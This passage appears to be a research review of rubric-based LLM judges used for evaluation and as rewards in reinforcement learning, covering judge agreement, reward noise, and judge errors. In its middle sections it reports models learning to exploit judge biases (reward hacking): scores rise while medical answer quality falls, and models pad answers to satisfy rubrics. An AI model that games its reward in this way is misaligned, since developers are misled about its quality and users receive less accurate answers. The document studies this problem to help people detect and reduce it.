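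Agreement between judges that wrote their own rubrics was only 0.22 and 0.25 for the two models tested. It rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges had to use the same five headings, such as content and style. Song and colleagues conclude that much reported agreement comes from a shared rubric rather than shared judgement. But judges with different rubrics measure different things, so they could disagree even if each graded well. The study also has no human scores, so it can't show which judges were right.

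Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with yes-or-no criteria. In *Autorubric*, agreement between their two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, depended on which research system they were grading:

| System | Kappa between the judges | Score from Claude | Score from Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.398 | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.497 | 0.620 | 0.771 |
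| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.654 | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The judges agreed most about the weakest system (0.654) and least about the strongest (0.398). About two-fifths of that gap arises because the verdicts on the strongest system were more lopsided. But the judges also split more often on the strongest system, on 24.6 percent of verdicts compared with 17.1 percent for the weakest.

In 75 percent of the disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion "met" and Claude did not. This raised some systems' scores more than others, which changed the gaps between them. Gemini's scores were higher than Claude's by 0.151 for OpenAI but only 0.039 for Grok, so OpenAI's lead over Grok was 0.15 with Gemini as the judge and 0.04 with Claude.

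Both judges nevertheless put the three systems in the same order overall. The top system's lead over the second was statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini. An earlier evaluation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had put OpenAI slightly ahead. On individual questions, the two judges gave the same full order only 23 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by guessing.

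### Random errors in training

A developer who uses verdicts as rewards needs them to be right about single outputs. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and the update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Answers from one model to one prompt tend to be much more alike than the outputs of competing systems, so one wrong verdict can decide which answer scores highest. But a training run contains thousands of these comparisons, so errors that vary at random may still cancel out.

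*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this kind of training to rubrics and treats the older method of checking an answer against a key as a rubric with one criterion.

Plesner and colleagues measured the effect of random errors by using unit tests in place of criteria, because running a test gives the true verdict. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and reversed some of the results. The model's score on 90 other problems was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct rewards. Reversing all the results for a group of answers 20 percent of the time lowered the final score by less than 1 point, doing so 30 percent of the time lowered it by 2 points, and doing so 40 percent of the time lowered it substantially. The interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the one measured.

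The arithmetic explains why the model kept learning. Let A be the amount by which an answer beats the group's average, in standard deviations. Reversing every result in the group turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At an error rate of 20 percent, the learning signal keeps 60 percent of its strength and has the correct direction on average. The multiplier is again Youden's J, which equals 1 − 2p here because the grader gets each kind of verdict wrong with probability p.

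However, reversing a whole group is a mild error. With a 10 percent error rate, reversing whole groups reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing individual test results reduced it to 0.854. Reversing individual results scrambles the order of the answers within a group, which is closer to what happens when a judge gets one criterion wrong on one answer. That result comes from only two runs.

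Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so no error persisted for it to learn. When they replaced the tests with judge models that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judges differed in how often they made errors and in the kinds of errors they made, and each was used in only one run, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

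Developers can also adjust training for known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this for maths checkers that reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model reviews the rejected answers, and the method estimates the error rate from those reviews and adjusts the training updates accordingly. But adjusting for an average error rate can't remove a mistake that the judge makes on every answer of a certain kind.

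### Errors that the model learns from

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied lasting errors by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two judges. On medical criteria, the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of verdicts, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92 percent. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria the judge had just started to mark "met" all three panel models rejected.

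With the weaker judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. New passes are more likely than other verdicts to be mistakes, so selecting them partly explains the starting levels. The rise matters more because it suggests that the weaker judge's mistakes increasingly shaped what the model learned.

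An error rate measured before training can therefore be far below the rate later in training. On answers from the untrained model, undeserved passes made up 10.3 percent of the weaker judge's medical verdicts, and a developer could not have predicted from that figure that most new passes would soon be wrong.

The weaker judge's reward kept rising while the model's answers got worse by an outside measure. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also finds that the choice of judge affects the trained model when the rubric stays the same, and it combines several judges' verdicts into the reward.

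The two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. Writers can avoid many of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria. Avoiding other common mistakes, such as crediting an answer that mentions a related topic but doesn't make the required claim, would require a better judge.

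Models don't learn to exploit every mistake a judge makes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Models learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. The review also reports that training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with specialised reward models, although the checklist judge was less accurate on a standard test. Evidently, the kinds of mistakes a judge makes matter as well as the number.

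Regrading with another judge can help developers detect the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model on instruction-following criteria with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and its score on 81 held-out prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4 mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rao and Callison-Burch had also used the held-out prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model, which probably inflated the 0.039 gain.

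### Rewards that are wrong even when the verdicts are right

Even training with the stronger judge did not improve Mahmoud and colleagues' model in every respect. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but according to *Checking the Checkers*, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise, and most of the criteria rewarded including content. HealthBench also uses a rubric, so the trained model's higher score on it doesn't show which judges were right.

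The source of the criteria matters as well as the accuracy of the verdicts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had judges choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs selected to be difficult. The judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria they wrote themselves. *Checking the Checkers* reports a smaller effect in training, where models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric's author had a reference answer to work from and 32.0 when the author had none.

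Adding up the verdicts into one score creates another error, because that score rewards or penalises everything in an answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* examined the reasoning in 1,000 solutions to maths problems. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong but would share the reward. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9 percent of the steps were correct but would share the penalty.

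Some of this cancels out during training, since a sound step should appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones. But training can still reward a useless habit that often accompanies success. In the paper's experiments, models trained with one rubric score per solution got stuck in repeated self-correction on 48.1 percent of attempts at a set of competition problems. An alternative method assigns each verdict to the step it concerns and keeps the rubric reward separate from the reward for a correct answer. This method reduced that share to 26.5 percent and raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.
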